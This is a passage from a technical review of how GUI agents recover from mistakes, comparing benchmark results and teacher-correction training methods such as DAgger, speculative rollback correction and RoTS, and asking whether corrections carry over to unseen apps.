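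Success falls as the number of steps after the mistake grows for every agent, apart from a small rise at the end for GUI-Owl-7B. This is a fairly direct form of compounding error, since the task and the original mistake stay the same and only the number of later steps changes. Bu and colleagues suggest that success falls because the computer gets further from the goal and the longer faulty history misleads the agent.

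The paper is inconsistent about depth 0. In its description of how the cases were built, the agent starts right after the mistake, but in its description of the experiments, depth 0 is a "verified-correct prefix", which would put the agent just before the mistake. This doesn't affect the fall from depth 1 to depth 5, which is 12.6 points for Qwen3-VL-Plus. But if depth 0 comes before the mistake, Qwen3-VL-Plus failed 45% of the time from a correct state, and the mistake and one further step added only nine points to its failure rate.

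On either reading, these scores do not measure $r$ directly, because the agent has to finish the task after it recovers. If it makes a mistake at the fifth step of the lunch expense, it still has 11 steps to get past. With $r=0.5$, the model predicts a success rate of $0.5\,p^{11}$, which is 38% at $e=0.05$ and 20% at $e=0.15$. An agent can therefore score low because it recovers badly or because it operates the app badly.

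The two GPT 5.1 rows suggest that operating the app matters a great deal. Adding Jedi-7B, a small model that takes over finding where to click, hardly changed how often the agent noticed the error, but it raised success at depth 5 from 11.2% to 29.1%.

To measure whether the agent noticed the error, Bu and colleagues had a vision-language model read the agent's first written thought after taking over. The model's judgments agreed with human judgments in at least 96% of the cases they checked. GPT 5.1 with Jedi-7B completed 44.2% of the tasks when it took over one step after the mistake, although it noticed the error in only 34.6% of cases overall. These figures don't quite fit the paper's claim that awareness is a prerequisite for recovery. An agent may notice the error after its first thought, or act correctly without mentioning it.

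Recovery also depended on the type of mistake. These are average success rates over five agents, for nine of the 11 types:

| Original mistake | Success afterwards |
|---|---|
| Typing error | 45.4% |
| Wrong button or menu item | 43.1% |
| Action with no effect | 42.6% |
| Imprecise click or drag | 35.2% |
| Skipped a necessary step | 28.6% |
| Lacked knowledge of the app or subject | 22.9% |
| Misunderstood the task | 16.7% |
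| Worked on the wrong file, cells or slide | 12.7% |
| Failed to stop when finished | 11.1% |

Agents recovered more often from slips in execution than from mistakes in planning or in judging their own progress. Opening the stray calendar in app A is a wrong-button mistake, a type near the top of the table. Mistaking app B's account button for its expense button looks similar on the screen, but its cause is closer to a lack of knowledge, which has about half the success rate. A new app may therefore lower $r$ by changing the kind of mistake the agent makes. The evidence is thin, since only 31 of the annotated mistakes involved a lack of knowledge, and such mistakes may occur in tasks that are harder anyway.

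All the cases come from failed runs, so they leave out every mistake that the original agent later fixed. This probably makes recovery look harder than it usually is. The paper also introduces a training method, RoTS, that adds recoveries to an agent's training data.

### Estimates of recovery vary widely

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested six agents on desktop workflows that span several applications. They recovered from only 4.5% to 10.0% of 2,250 faulty states, depending on the test condition. The recovery rate was 7.0% to 12.2% when the path from the mistake stayed within one application and 2.5% to 8.5% when it crossed three or more. When the path crossed more than one application, every agent that recovered had gone back to the one where the mistake began.

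Even the newest models usually fail to recover from errors, at least in tasks where agents call software tools instead of using a screen. In *SecondChance* (2026), the best model, GPT-6.1-sol, completed 16% of recoveries on its own and 27% when given a repair plan. Recovery is a stricter standard than task success. In AppWorld, one of the three environments tested, 40 of the 84 runs that completed their task left the original error in place.

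A more favourable estimate comes from specialist software. *MatToolBench* (2026), a materials science benchmark, examined runs by one agent, Doubao-seed-1-8. In about 30% of the runs that used a graphical interface, the agent clicked on the wrong element at least once, and in half of those it corrected itself. That would make $r$ roughly 0.5 for misplaced clicks, though the figure counts runs and not individual mistakes. In one run that never recovered, the agent was supposed to arrange two spectra side by side, but its repeated misclicks had opened 19 data grids by step 40.

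Some of the spread may come from whether an agent recognizes that it should go back. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether desktop agents placed in faulty states restored an earlier, intact one. Agents left to carry on with the task rarely did. Agents that were given the earlier screen and explicitly told to return to it succeeded more than ten times as often. An agent can finish a task without restoring an earlier state, so the low rate for agents left alone understates $r$. But the contrast suggests that agents often can get back and don't recognize that they should. If so, correction in app A might teach a habit that is useful in other apps.

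In a separate experiment, Bang and colleagues took OSWorld tasks that the agent EvoCUA-32B had failed and restarted it one step before its error. This worked better than starting the task from scratch, especially when the agent had only a few attempts. The result is a good reason to build agents that can return to an earlier step. It is weaker evidence about what caused the failures, because an agent that resumes partway through a task has fewer steps left to get wrong, and would do better even if mistakes never led to further mistakes.

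### The same goal in a different app

Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, kept the user's goal fixed and changed the app. Their benchmark, AnyAppBench, has 100 tasks in ten categories, such as finance, contacts and notes. It uses the 11 AndroidWorld apps for those categories and 41 other Android apps that do the same jobs, giving 520 task-app pairs. Each task has the same instruction, starting data and success condition in every app. A separate program checks the result for each pair, and a person confirmed that the task was possible in that app with the agents' six basic actions.

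Eleven agents that worked from the instruction alone completed 38.7% of tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones. The finance tasks are the most similar to the lunch expense task. On five finance tasks taken from AndroidWorld, all 13 agents in the study averaged 56.9% in the original app, Pro Expense, and between 25.7% and 41.5% in the five new apps. Gemini-3.1-Pro succeeded in 93.3% of its runs in Pro Expense, 80.0% in My Expenses and only 26.7% in Oinkoin, with 15 runs in each app. How much an agent's success rate falls therefore depends heavily on which app the user chooses as app B.

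Tran and colleagues report that the agents with the best scores in the original apps lost the most. The table covers the tasks that come from AndroidWorld, with the last column worked out from their figures:

| Agent | Original apps | New apps | Points lost | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 81.1% | 52.1% | 29.0 | 36% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.4% | 41.8% | 18.6 | 31% |
| UI Voyager-4B | 53.9% | 28.6% | 25.3 | 47% |
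| GUI-Owl-7B | 31.6% | 19.5% | 12.1 | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.7% | 17.7% | 3.0 | 14% |

This is partly arithmetic, since an agent that starts at 20.7% can't lose 29 points. GUI-Owl-7B lost a slightly larger share of its successes than Gemini did. UI Voyager-4B may have been fitted to the benchmark. In the original apps, it completed 53.9% of the AndroidWorld tasks but only 23.2% of the newly written ones, while the average completion rate across all 13 agents was almost the same for both sets.

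The next experiment tested whether the agents lacked a plan. Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote a short list of sub-goals from each instruction, without seeing any app, and five agents attempted the tasks with and without the list. With the list, success rose from 37.8% to 40.9% in five of the categories and fell from 18.3% to 14.8% in the other five, which included finance. Where the lists helped, they seemed to help more in the original apps than in the new ones, though the uncertainty is large. Success rose from 48% to 70% in Google Contacts, an original app, but fell from 35% to 20% in Simple Contacts Pro SE, a new one.

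A generic plan did not close the gap. Tran and colleagues conclude that agents in an unfamiliar app don't know where to find each control. That is plausible, but a plan written without seeing the app can also be wrong for it. App B, for example, might require the user to create an account before adding an expense.

Their failure labels could in principle settle whether agents plan badly or click badly. Gemini-3.1-Pro, acting as a judge, gave each of 4,529 failed runs one of six labels:

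- planning
- grounding, which means picking the wrong place on the screen
- a mixture of planning and grounding
- execution or tooling, such as a malformed command
- environment or evaluator, such as an app crash or a faulty check
- unknown

Planning, grounding and mixed errors together accounted for 79.5% of failures in the original apps and 75.2% in the new ones. Execution and tooling errors rose from 11.3% to 18.3%.

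The individual labels are not reliable enough to say more. Human annotators labelled 559 failed runs, and Gemini's label matched theirs in 45.1% of them. The match rose to 75.3% when the   question was only whether planning or grounding was involved at all. Labels from a second judge, Qwen3-VL-30B, matched the human labels in 36.4% of runs and Gemini's in 25.9%. Only one person labelled each run, so we can't tell how often human annotators would agree with each other. The labels also give only the dominant cause of each failed run, so they don't show whether the agent was still on the correct path when things went wrong.

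### One drop, three explanations

The two-number model shows how little a success rate reveals about drift. Suppose for simplicity that every task in AnyAppBench takes 15 steps and that all apps of a kind are equally hard. Any of these changes would then produce the drop from 38.7% to 27.3%:

| What changes in the new apps | Original apps | New apps |
|---|---|---|
| More mistakes on the correct path, with no recovery | $e=0.061$ | $e=0.083$ |
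| Less recovery, with $e$ fixed at 0.10 | $r=0.41$ | $r=0.19$ |
| A longer route, with $e$ fixed at 0.061 and no recovery | 15 steps | about 20.5 steps |

The last row matters because AnyAppBench doesn't control for workflow length, which Tran and colleagues acknowledge can differ between apps with the same function. Some of the loss may therefore come from apps that need more taps, which would make the task harder even for an agent that knew those apps well.

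GUI-RobustEval's results can't distinguish between the rows, because it tests recovery in OSWorld's applications and has no separate set of unseen apps. AnyAppBench includes unseen apps but doesn't record which screens the agents reached by mistake. Neither study measures $e$ and $r$ on the same unseen apps.

The recorded test by Xie and colleagues partly solves this problem, since it excludes drift and keeps the route the same length. Leaving four apps out of the cloned agent's training cut its share of perfect runs on those apps from 82% to 52%. If errors are independent, that share is $(1-e)^T$, so the error rate per step was about three times as high, matching the increase from 0.05 to 0.15 in the model. The test covered only one small agent model and a few dozen tasks, but it is evidence that an unseen app raises $e$ considerably before any drift begins. It doesn't show whether $r$ also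 falls.

AnyAppBench is also weaker evidence about unseen apps than its design suggests. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that its 41 apps are new to the benchmark but may not be new to the agents. Gemini may have done better in My Expenses than in Oinkoin because it had seen screenshots only of My Expenses, or because Oinkoin is harder to use. If some agents already knew some of the new apps, the true loss in an unseen app could be larger than 11.4 points.

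To measure $e$ and $r$ separately, researchers would need live runs in apps kept out of the agent's training, with every step labelled. Tools for this already exist. AndroidWorld-Generalization, as *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026) describes it, tests unseen apps separately from unseen tasks. Zhang and colleagues' app maps show when an agent leaves the correct path and when it returns. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) labels each mistake as a fresh fault or a consequence of an earlier one. In an unseen app, $e$ would be the rate of fresh faults on the correct path, and $r$ would be the share of departures from that path that ended in a return.

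## Does teacher correction work for GUI agents?

The first tests of DAgger used linear models and simple games. Researchers have since tried it on language-model agents, and the best-controlled experiments involve agents that fix software bugs by typing commands. These agents also face covariate shift, because each command changes what they read next.

### Correction in coding agents

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, had the student (the model in training) start fixing a bug. At a random turn among the first 30, a stronger model (the expert) took over and finished the task. The researchers kept only the runs whose fix passed the project's tests and that had no long repetitive loops, then trained the student on the expert's part of those runs.

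Their larger student, with 32 billion parameters, initially solved 31.2% of the 500 real bugs in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Training on 3,000 complete expert runs raised this to 36.0%. When 961 corrected runs replaced about a third of the expert runs, it reached 40.0%. The two datasets were nearly the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the extra four points, or 20 bugs. In early trials, the mixture also did better than either kind of data alone.

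Leaving out the student's turns was essential for the 32-billion-parameter model. When Lauffer and colleagues trained it on those turns as well, it solved 31.8%, hardly more than before training. All the training episodes had ended in success, but an episode can succeed despite bad actions along the way. Suppose a GUI agent opens the stray calendar in app A, and the teacher closes it and records the lunch. Training on the whole episode would teach the agent to open the calendar. Including the student's turns made no difference for a seven-billion-parameter student, which solved 17% of a smaller set of bugs either way, up from 13.3%.

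The study also measured drift by converting the history of each run into a list of numbers and comparing students with the expert turn by turn. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose steeply until about turn 30 and then kept rising, even though the students had learned by cloning that expert. Some of the distance may be harmless, since two agents can fix a bug in different ways.

In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li and colleagues stayed closer to the original algorithm, with a teacher's label on every turn and a share of teacher turns that shrinks as training goes on. The table shows the share of bugs that two small students solved, on the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the team could run:

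| Training | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Cloning of successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The strongest baseline was on-policy distillation, in which the student works alone and training moves the probabilities it assigns to its own output towards the teacher's. DAgger beat it by 3.9 points for the smaller student and 3.6 points for the larger, or about 18 and 17 bugs.

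DAgger was already ahead after 3,000 training examples, when the smaller student solved 20% of a 100-bug subset with DAgger and 13% with on-policy distillation. Li and colleagues explain that a weak student working alone soon reaches a dead end, so the teacher ends up commenting on hopeless situations. If the teacher takes some of the turns, more runs get far enough to be useful.

They also found the pattern that covariate shift theory predicts. Early in cloning, a measure of disagreement between student and teacher on the student's own runs fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, but it then rose to 0.126. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10.

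Teacher correction is easier for coding agents than for GUI agents. A program can restore a code repository exactly, and the project's tests show whether a fix works. An app may keep its data on a remote server, where it is harder to restore, and often nothing checks the result automatically.

### Rolling back to the first harmful action

The method in *Speculative Rollback Correction for Quality-Diverse Web Agent Imitation*, SRC for short, adapts correction to web and desktop apps that a program can reset. Instead of labelling every screen, the teacher reviews a few actions at a time. Applied to the lunch expense in app A, one cycle would go like this:

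1. The student takes up to $K$ actions, with $K=3$ by default. It taps the plus button, then the date field by mistake, then a day in the calendar.
2. The teacher looks at the screenshots from before each action and the final screen. It either accepts all the actions or names the first harmful one, which here is the tap on the date field.
3. The program resets the app and replays the actions before that point, so the empty expense form is open again.
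4. In a second query, the teacher sees the form and gives the right action, a tap on the amount field. This becomes a training example, and the program carries out the tap.
5. The student continues from there.

At the end of the episode, a program checks whether the task is done. Successful episodes go into an archive if they contain at most 60 actions, four repeated actions and six corrections. The archive groups each task's episodes by length, most common type of action and number of corrections, and keeps at most three per group. The student then trains by ordinary behavior cloning on the teacher's corrections and the archived episodes.

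On WebArena-Infinity, a benchmark of simulated web apps, SRC produced 977 successful episodes and 9,183 training examples. Only 14.2% of the examples were teacher actions, and the rest were student actions that the teacher had accepted. The SRC teacher screened the student's actions, while the teacher in Lauffer and colleagues' study only took over from the student. Their result might suggest that so many student actions would do harm, but it may not apply to SRC because of this screening.

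The table compares the trained agent with alternatives. None of these agents had a teacher's help during the test. "Random switch" imitates the method of Lauffer and colleagues. "Correction afterwards" imitates LEAP, the method from *Better than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024). In LEAP, a teacher with extra information corrects a run after the student finishes it.

| Training | WebArena-Infinity | WebArena-Lite | OSWorld subset |
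|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 15.2% | 23.47% |
| Cloning of expert demonstrations | 25.3% | 20.5% | 27.22% |
| Random switch | 20.4% | 17.0% | not tested |
| Correction afterwards | 31.8% | 26.8% | not tested |
| Cloning plus SRC | 35.0% | 24.0% | 40.15% |

SRC improved on cloning in all three benchmarks. On WebArena-Infinity, it barely changed success on easy tasks (66.9% to 67.3%), but raised it from 42.3% to 56.2% on medium tasks and from 11.5% to 22.3% on hard ones. Compounding error would produce this pattern, because harder tasks also take more actions. Kimi K2.5, a commercial model, needed 5.3 actions for the easy tasks it completed and 14.3 for the hard ones.

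Some of the gain on WebArena-Infinity may also come from persistence rather than better choices. The cloned agent averaged 12.1 actions per episode, compared with 28.1 for the SRC agent, so it may have given up too soon. Persistence can't explain the OSWorld result, where the SRC agent used slightly fewer actions than the cloned one.

The other rows weaken the case for SRC in particular. Correcting finished runs beat SRC by 2.8 points on WebArena-Lite. Random switching did worse than plain cloning on both web benchmarks, although a similar method had helped coding agents. *Speculative Rollback Correction* doesn't report whether its version of random switching left out the student's actions, removed repetitive runs or mixed in expert demonstrations. Lauffer and colleagues found that all these choices mattered, so this baseline may be weaker than their method.

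### Problems with the SRC evidence

On WebArena-Infinity, SRC scored 9.7 points higher than cloning, but some of that gain may be due to additional data. The SRC agent starts from the cloned agent and trains on thousands more examples, and the comparison has no control group trained on an equal number of extra demonstrations. Lauffer and colleagues included such a control, and their corrected runs scored four points higher than the control.

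The test tasks may also have been the training tasks. *Speculative Rollback Correction* describes no division between the two. WebArena-Infinity has 260 easy, 260 medium and 1,100 hard tasks, and weighting the success rates by those counts reproduces the overall rates for both data collection and the final test, which is consistent with both using every task. Of 100 test tasks analysed in more detail, 94 also had runs from data collection. If the tasks were the same, the 35.0% score measures how well the agent does on tasks where a teacher has already corrected it. The comparison with the cloned agent would still be fair if that agent had demonstrations of the same tasks, but neither score would measure performance on new tasks.

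The apps also appear to be the same, since data collection and testing both used WebArena-Infinity. The OSWorld subset, which covers the Chrome browser, the operating system and LibreOffice, could be a more independent test. But the teacher also helped the student through runs on OSWorld, and it is unclear from the paper whether those runs were used for training.

The number of teacher queries is also uncertain. One table lists 12.01 per WebArena-Infinity task, which would be less than half of the 27.42 for correcting finished runs. A more detailed table, apparently for the same collection, lists 27.72 per completed task, which would mean no reduction. That table's 41,252 queries consist of 23,700 reviews and 17,552 corrections. The corrections alone come to 11.8 per completed task, so the 12.01 figure may leave out the reviews.

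In the last round of data collection, the teacher made 34.84 corrections per task, up from 8.54 in the round before, while success during collection rose only from 37.5% to 37.8%. The archive became somewhat more varied, growing from 232 kinds of solution to 259.

The researchers also tried to show directly that SRC reduces harmful drift. On the 100 selected tasks, they measured how close each agent's screens came to those in successful expert runs:

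| Agent | Task success | Average distance from expert screens | Groups of successful screens reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with random switch | 0% | 0.031 | 75.7% |
| Trained with SRC | 74.0% | 0.035 | 82.4% |

The SRC agent reached more groups of successful screens but was slightly further from them on average. That may be acceptable, because another valid route can pass through different screens. A bigger problem for the measure is that the agent in the first row failed every task but stayed closer to the expert's screens than the successful agent did, so closeness is a poor indicator of whether an agent is on its way to finishing. The comparison also omits the cloned agent, whose drift SRC is supposed to reduce.

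### Learning what to do after a mistake

Once the program has rolled back to the expense form, the teacher's correction shows how to avoid the calendar but not how to close it. The data of Xie and colleagues has the same gap. SRC can fill part of this gap because it sometimes lets a rejected branch continue separately, where the student has to find its own way back, and keeps the branch if the student still finishes the task.

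*Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) trains an agent to continue from screens it reached on its own, including after mistakes. The agent first acts alone for $k$ steps, with $k$ ranging from 1 to 20, and may go wrong. A second copy of the same model then takes over from the live screen, using written guidance that Gemini-3-Pro prepares from earlier successes and failures on the task. The guidance covers a plan, the important controls, known traps and signs that the task is complete. If the second copy succeeds, its actions become training examples, and the first $k$ steps serve only as history. The final agent works without the guidance.

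In app A, the note might include a warning that tapping the date opens a calendar and that pressing "back" closes it. The agent would learn to press "back" there without needing the note. Across three models, this method raised success rates on OSWorld-Verified, an updated version of the desktop benchmark, from the low 30s to over 50%. The training data also included expert demonstrations and the agents' own successful runs, so the whole rise can't be attributed to the continuations.

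RoTS, the training method of Bu and colleagues, searches systematically for mistakes and recoveries. For each of 20,000 desktop tasks, an agent makes four attempts from the same starting point, and a judge model sorts them into successes and failures. These attempts form a tree, which RoTS extends for 32 rounds in two ways. On a successful branch, it looks for a fragile screen, where many of the actions the agent might choose are wrong, and restarts the agent there to provoke new failures. On a failed branch, a model compares the run with neighbouring runs, locates the error and writes advice. An agent given that advice then tries to finish the task from the error state.

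The finished tree has 68 runs per task. Judge models pick out the correct steps, even from failed runs, and training uses only these steps as labels. The largest model trained this way, with 32 billion parameters, completed 47.4% of OSWorld tasks, up from 3.9% for the general model it started from. Recovery alone can't explain that gain, since nine in ten of the 800,000 training examples were ordinary steps.

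Smaller experiments separate the effect of recoveries from the effect of general GUI training. Bu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples from different sources. They tested it on OSWorld and on GUI-RobustEval, their benchmark of recovery from mistakes:

| Ordinary steps | Recovery steps (10% of the data) | Success after a mistake | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 10.4% | 15.3% |
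| Human | From human mistakes | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| Human | From agents' mistakes | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| RoTS | From agents' mistakes | 22.1% | 21.4% |

The second and third rows come close to a direct test of DAgger's principle on screens. Both use the same amount of recovery data, but recoveries from agents' mistakes raised success after a mistake by eight points more than recoveries from human mistakes did. On OSWorld, the difference was 2.7 points, or about ten tasks. The two kinds of recovery may also differ in other ways, since people produced one and models given advice produced the other.

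However, the mistakes came from three other agents, including OpenCUA-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, rather than from the student, which learned from a fixed dataset. Training on typical agent mistakes may therefore be enough, without a separate round of correction for every new student. Correction would then take much less work, because several models could share one dataset.

Recovery examples also help only up to a point. The OSWorld score was highest, at 21.4%, when they made up 10% of the data. At 30%, it dropped to 14.8%, lower than with no recovery examples. Bu and colleagues attribute this to ineffective reflection. Training on too many mistakes may lead an agent to look for them where there are none, and even the final models in their study sometimes spent too many actions re-examining their own work.

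### When the teacher steps in

A teacher who reviews every action may have too little evidence to judge it, while one who waits may let the agent get into trouble. The SRC researchers varied $K$, the number of actions between reviews, on tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, GitLab and the settings of Linear, a project management app:

| Actions between reviews ($K$) | Success with the teacher's help | Teacher queries | Branches accepted |
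|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.6% | 3,324 | 63.7% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 2,529 | 37.1% |
| 5 | 50.6% | 2,589 | 23.0% |
| 7 | 50.6% | 1,831 | 20.9% |

*Speculative Rollback Correction* recommends $K=3$ as the best compromise. The percentages imply 320 tasks, so $K=3$ beat $K=7$ by only four tasks, and it used 38% more queries. These scores also come from the student working with the teacher during data collection. The experiment didn't train a separate agent for each value of $K$, so it can't show which value produces the best training data.

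Reviewing every action ($K=1$) seems to work worse than $K=3$. In GitLab, the teacher accepted 85% of actions at $K=1$ and stepped in 40 times. At $K=3$ it stepped in 116 times, and success rose from 22.1% to 28.6%. This may be because many wrong actions look harmless until the next screen appears. For example, an agent that taps the date field might be checking the date or about to enter the price there, and the teacher can only tell which from what the agent does next.

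In coding, the exact timing of the handover mattered less. Lauffer and colleagues compared runs in which the expert took over at turns 0 to 6, 7 to 15 and 16 to 30. The trained students solved 31%, 32.4% and 32.6% of the bugs, a difference of eight bugs between the earliest and latest handovers. Coding runs can last up to 80 turns, so an expert who takes over at turn 30 still has time to fix the student's mistakes.

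Web tasks are shorter. Kimi K2.5 needed about 10.5 actions on average for the WebArena-Infinity tasks it completed. A random handover can easily come before the agent has made a mistake, making the episode close to an ordinary demonstration. It can also come after the agent has declared the task finished. This may help explain why random switching did so poorly there.

### What the teacher knows

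Recovering from someone else's mistake can be harder than doing the task correctly from the start. Choudhury and Sodhi therefore give the teacher information the student won't have. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site that the agent operates through text, that information identifies the product the user wants. The teacher reads the student's failed runs and rewrites the reasoning and actions at the steps that need it. The student trains on these corrections and the earlier data, then tries again.

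The eight-billion-parameter student improved from 29.4% to 61.8% on WebShop. Its teacher, GPT-4o, scored 58.4% when it did the tasks without the hidden information. A student can therefore outperform its teacher, because the advice the teacher gives when it has the answer is better than the actions it takes without it.

The teacher doesn't have to be a stronger model. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, an eight-billion-parameter model raised its success rate from 65.7% to 82.1% by acting as its own teacher with access to hidden information. The guidance in *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation* works on a similar principle.

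Too much hidden information makes the corrections useless, though, just as an agent can't learn to type a price that only the teacher remembers. Choudhury and Sodhi express the trade-off in a bound on the student's average reward per step:

$$\frac{J(\pi)}{T} \;\geq\; \frac{J(\pi^E)}{T} - H\,(\epsilon + \gamma)$$

Here $J$ is total reward, $\pi^E$ is the teacher with the hidden information, and $H$ measures how well the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes. The gap $\epsilon$ is the smallest possible difference between the teacher and a student without that information, and $\gamma$ is the regret from DAgger's theory. Giving the teacher more information raises its reward but also increases $\epsilon$.

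In ALFWorld, students reached 73.1% with a teacher that used very little hidden information, about 91% with one that used a moderate amount, and 5.2% with one that used it freely. The best teachers used what they knew to choose good advice but justified it with reasons the student could have worked out, such as checking where mugs usually are.

The teacher may also misread what happened on the screen. The three judge models in RoTS agreed with human annotators between 88.7% and 90.6% of the time. If disagreements were independent, a judge with 90% agreement would match a person on all 15 actions of the lunch expense task in about one run in five. RoTS can discard doubtful examples, but a teacher working with the student live has to decide immediately.

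### Two tasks that stayed at zero

Chandok and Park (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation*, report a clear failure of DAgger. They trained a small model to label scientific images by clicking in a graphical interface. Two of their nine tasks involve tracking animals and their limbs through video, and demonstrations of these two take 200 to 660 actions. The cloned model never succeeded on either.

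The researchers then ran one round of DAgger. They collected 50 episodes per task, in which the model chose about 90% of the actions and a program with access to the right answers chose the rest. After further training on a mixture of old and new data, the model still scored 0% on both tasks and placed no markers in 60 test episodes. Chandok and Park conclude that the model failed because the tasks are too hard for it, not because of compounding error.

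The result supports the first part of that conclusion better than the second. DAgger relies on repeated rounds, but this experiment had only one small round. The model also had access to only the last 20 screens of an episode with hundreds of actions, while the program that corrected it had access to the full state of the task. Much like the over-informed teacher in ALFWorld, such a program can give labels that depend on information no longer in the model's input.

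Other results from the study suggest that the model lacked something more basic than the ability to recover from errors. On the limb task, it placed only 37.1% of markers within five pixels of the right spot, even with a perfect history. It already made most of its errors on the demonstrator's own screens, so labels from other screens could add little. Gemini 3 Flash completed the other task in 53.1% of its attempts with a written description of the current state, so the interface was usable. The small model may have needed a better record of what it had done.

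In the same study, results were more encouraging on an easier task, marking coloured dots in order. About 9% of the placements in the demonstrations were deliberate mistakes, each followed by a click on "undo". After training, only 1.0% of the model's own placements were mistakes. When the researchers started the model just after a mistake, it clicked "undo" almost every time. Demonstrations that include mistakes and repairs can therefore teach recovery without a live teacher.

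### Several routes to the same result

A user can open the expense form in app A with the plus button or from a menu. If a teacher expects the plus button and marks the menu as wrong, correction makes the agent worse. The SRC teacher is instructed to accept any branch that makes progress, even one it would not have chosen, and to accept when in doubt.

*ComputerSD* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when advice doesn't match the agent's route. Its method combines reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for finishing a task, with feedback on each action. After every action, an analyser model compares the screens before and after, scores the action, and writes advice on what the agent should have done on the earlier screen.

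The agent then re-reads its own answer alongside this advice. Training can reinforce words that become more likely and suppress words that become less likely. These shifts are unreliable on their own, since more than 80% of the words in correct steps became less likely. The method therefore gives more weight to shifts that agree with the analyser's score.

On OSWorld-Verified, a general model with eight billion parameters scored 37.9% when trained with rewards for finished tasks alone and 39.8% with the feedback added. A model specialised in computer use went from 43.8% to 47.9%. When Du and colleagues replaced the feedback with advice written before the run, the general model did worse than with no advice. It also did worse when they ignored the analyser's score. Advice from a reference run is written for an agent that is still on the reference route, so an agent that took the menu gets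 instructions for a screen it isn't on.

Even matching feedback didn't always help. On tasks from the app categories used in training, the general model scored 47.5% with the feedback and 48.2% without it, while the specialised model gained 3.5 points. A teacher's comments may add little where the agent can already learn enough from the reward for finishing.

### Apps that a program can reset

Most of these methods need to return an app to an earlier state, some of them many times per task. SRC does this by resetting the app and replaying every accepted action. If the student goes wrong at actions 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 of the 15-action lunch expense task, the program replays 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 actions, or 40 in total. DAgger needs no replay because the teacher labels each screen in place and the run continues, but it still needs a fresh start for each episode.

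Replay can also fail without warning, because a notification or an automatic update can change the screen so that the same taps have a different effect. Bu and colleagues switched off notifications and automatic updates in their virtual computers and had a model discard runs that no longer matched. SRC has to replay mouse movements as well as clicks, because some buttons appear only when the pointer is over them.

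Simulated apps and virtual computers allow all this, but a user's own phone generally doesn't. If app A keeps its expenses on a company server, resetting the phone won't remove an expense the agent has already submitted or reverse a payment. *Speculative Rollback Correction* lists irreversible workflows and hidden changes among the settings where its method doesn't work well.

The experiments also used far more data and labor than three demonstrations and one user could provide. Lauffer and colleagues' larger student had trained on 2,000 expert runs before its first correction, and RoTS used three agents to attempt 20,000 tasks. For the lunch expense, a person who reviewed the agent every three actions would make at least five decisions per run and also have to correct each mistake. With only one app to teach, recording a few more demonstrations with deliberate mistakes and repairs might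 take that person less time.

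## Do corrections carry over to an app that was never corrected?

Suppose a teacher corrects the agent in app A until it closes the stray calendar every time, and the user then switches to app B. The corrections may have taught the agent general habits, such as going back after a wrong tap, searching for a missing control, and checking the result before it stops. If so, correcting an agent in some apps would also help users in others. But the agent may fail in app B mainly because it doesn't know that app, in which case someone would have to correct it there. These explanations could both be partly true. DAgger's theory covers only an agent corrected in the app where it will work.

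### Why the guarantee stops at app A

The handover argument behind DAgger's bound works in any app, as long as every quantity in it comes from that app. For app B it gives

$$J_B(\pi) \;\leq\; J_B(\pi_B^*) + u_B\,T_B\,\epsilon_B$$

where $\pi_B^*$ is a teacher who knows app B and $\epsilon_B$ is how often the agent disagrees with that teacher on the screens it reaches there. Running DAgger in app A reduces $\epsilon_A$. It provides no labels from app B, so $\epsilon_B$ could be anything. An error rate of 0.5 there, instead of the 0.05 assumed for app A, would raise the bound from 1.5 lost steps to all 15. Recoverability can also be worse, for example if app B sends a payment on a single tap.

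Correction in app B may still be unnecessary, because habits learned in app A might lower $\epsilon_B$ a great deal, but this has to be tested.

A guarantee for unseen apps would have to treat apps as random draws from some population, with DAgger running in a sample of $M$ of them. Even for a policy fixed before anyone chose the sample, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, only limits how far the population's error rate can exceed the sample's to

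$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2M}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. For 12 apps and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 35 percentage points. Getting it down to five points would take about 600 apps, and a policy trained on the same apps needs a larger allowance still.

### Practice in twelve apps, tested in five others

To test this directly, a teacher would correct an agent in some apps, and the agent would then be compared in other apps with one given the same amount of extra demonstration data. The OSWorld gain from Speculative Rollback Correction isn't clear evidence that corrections carry over, because the teacher also helped with runs on OSWorld. The best substitute evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which also trains the agent on screens it reached through its own actions, including mistakes, but uses a success signal instead of a teacher.

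A reinforcement learning reward carries much less information than a teacher's correction. If the agent opens the calendar by mistake, a teacher labels the screen "press back". A reinforcement learning agent has to press "back" by itself and then finish the task before it gets any reward. In the usual method, group relative policy optimization, the agent attempts the same task several times, and training makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely. Every action in an attempt gets the same credit, so a successful attempt also reinforces the mistaken tap that opened the calendar. Poor carry-over from reinforcement learning therefore doesn't rule out better carry-over from a teacher's corrections.

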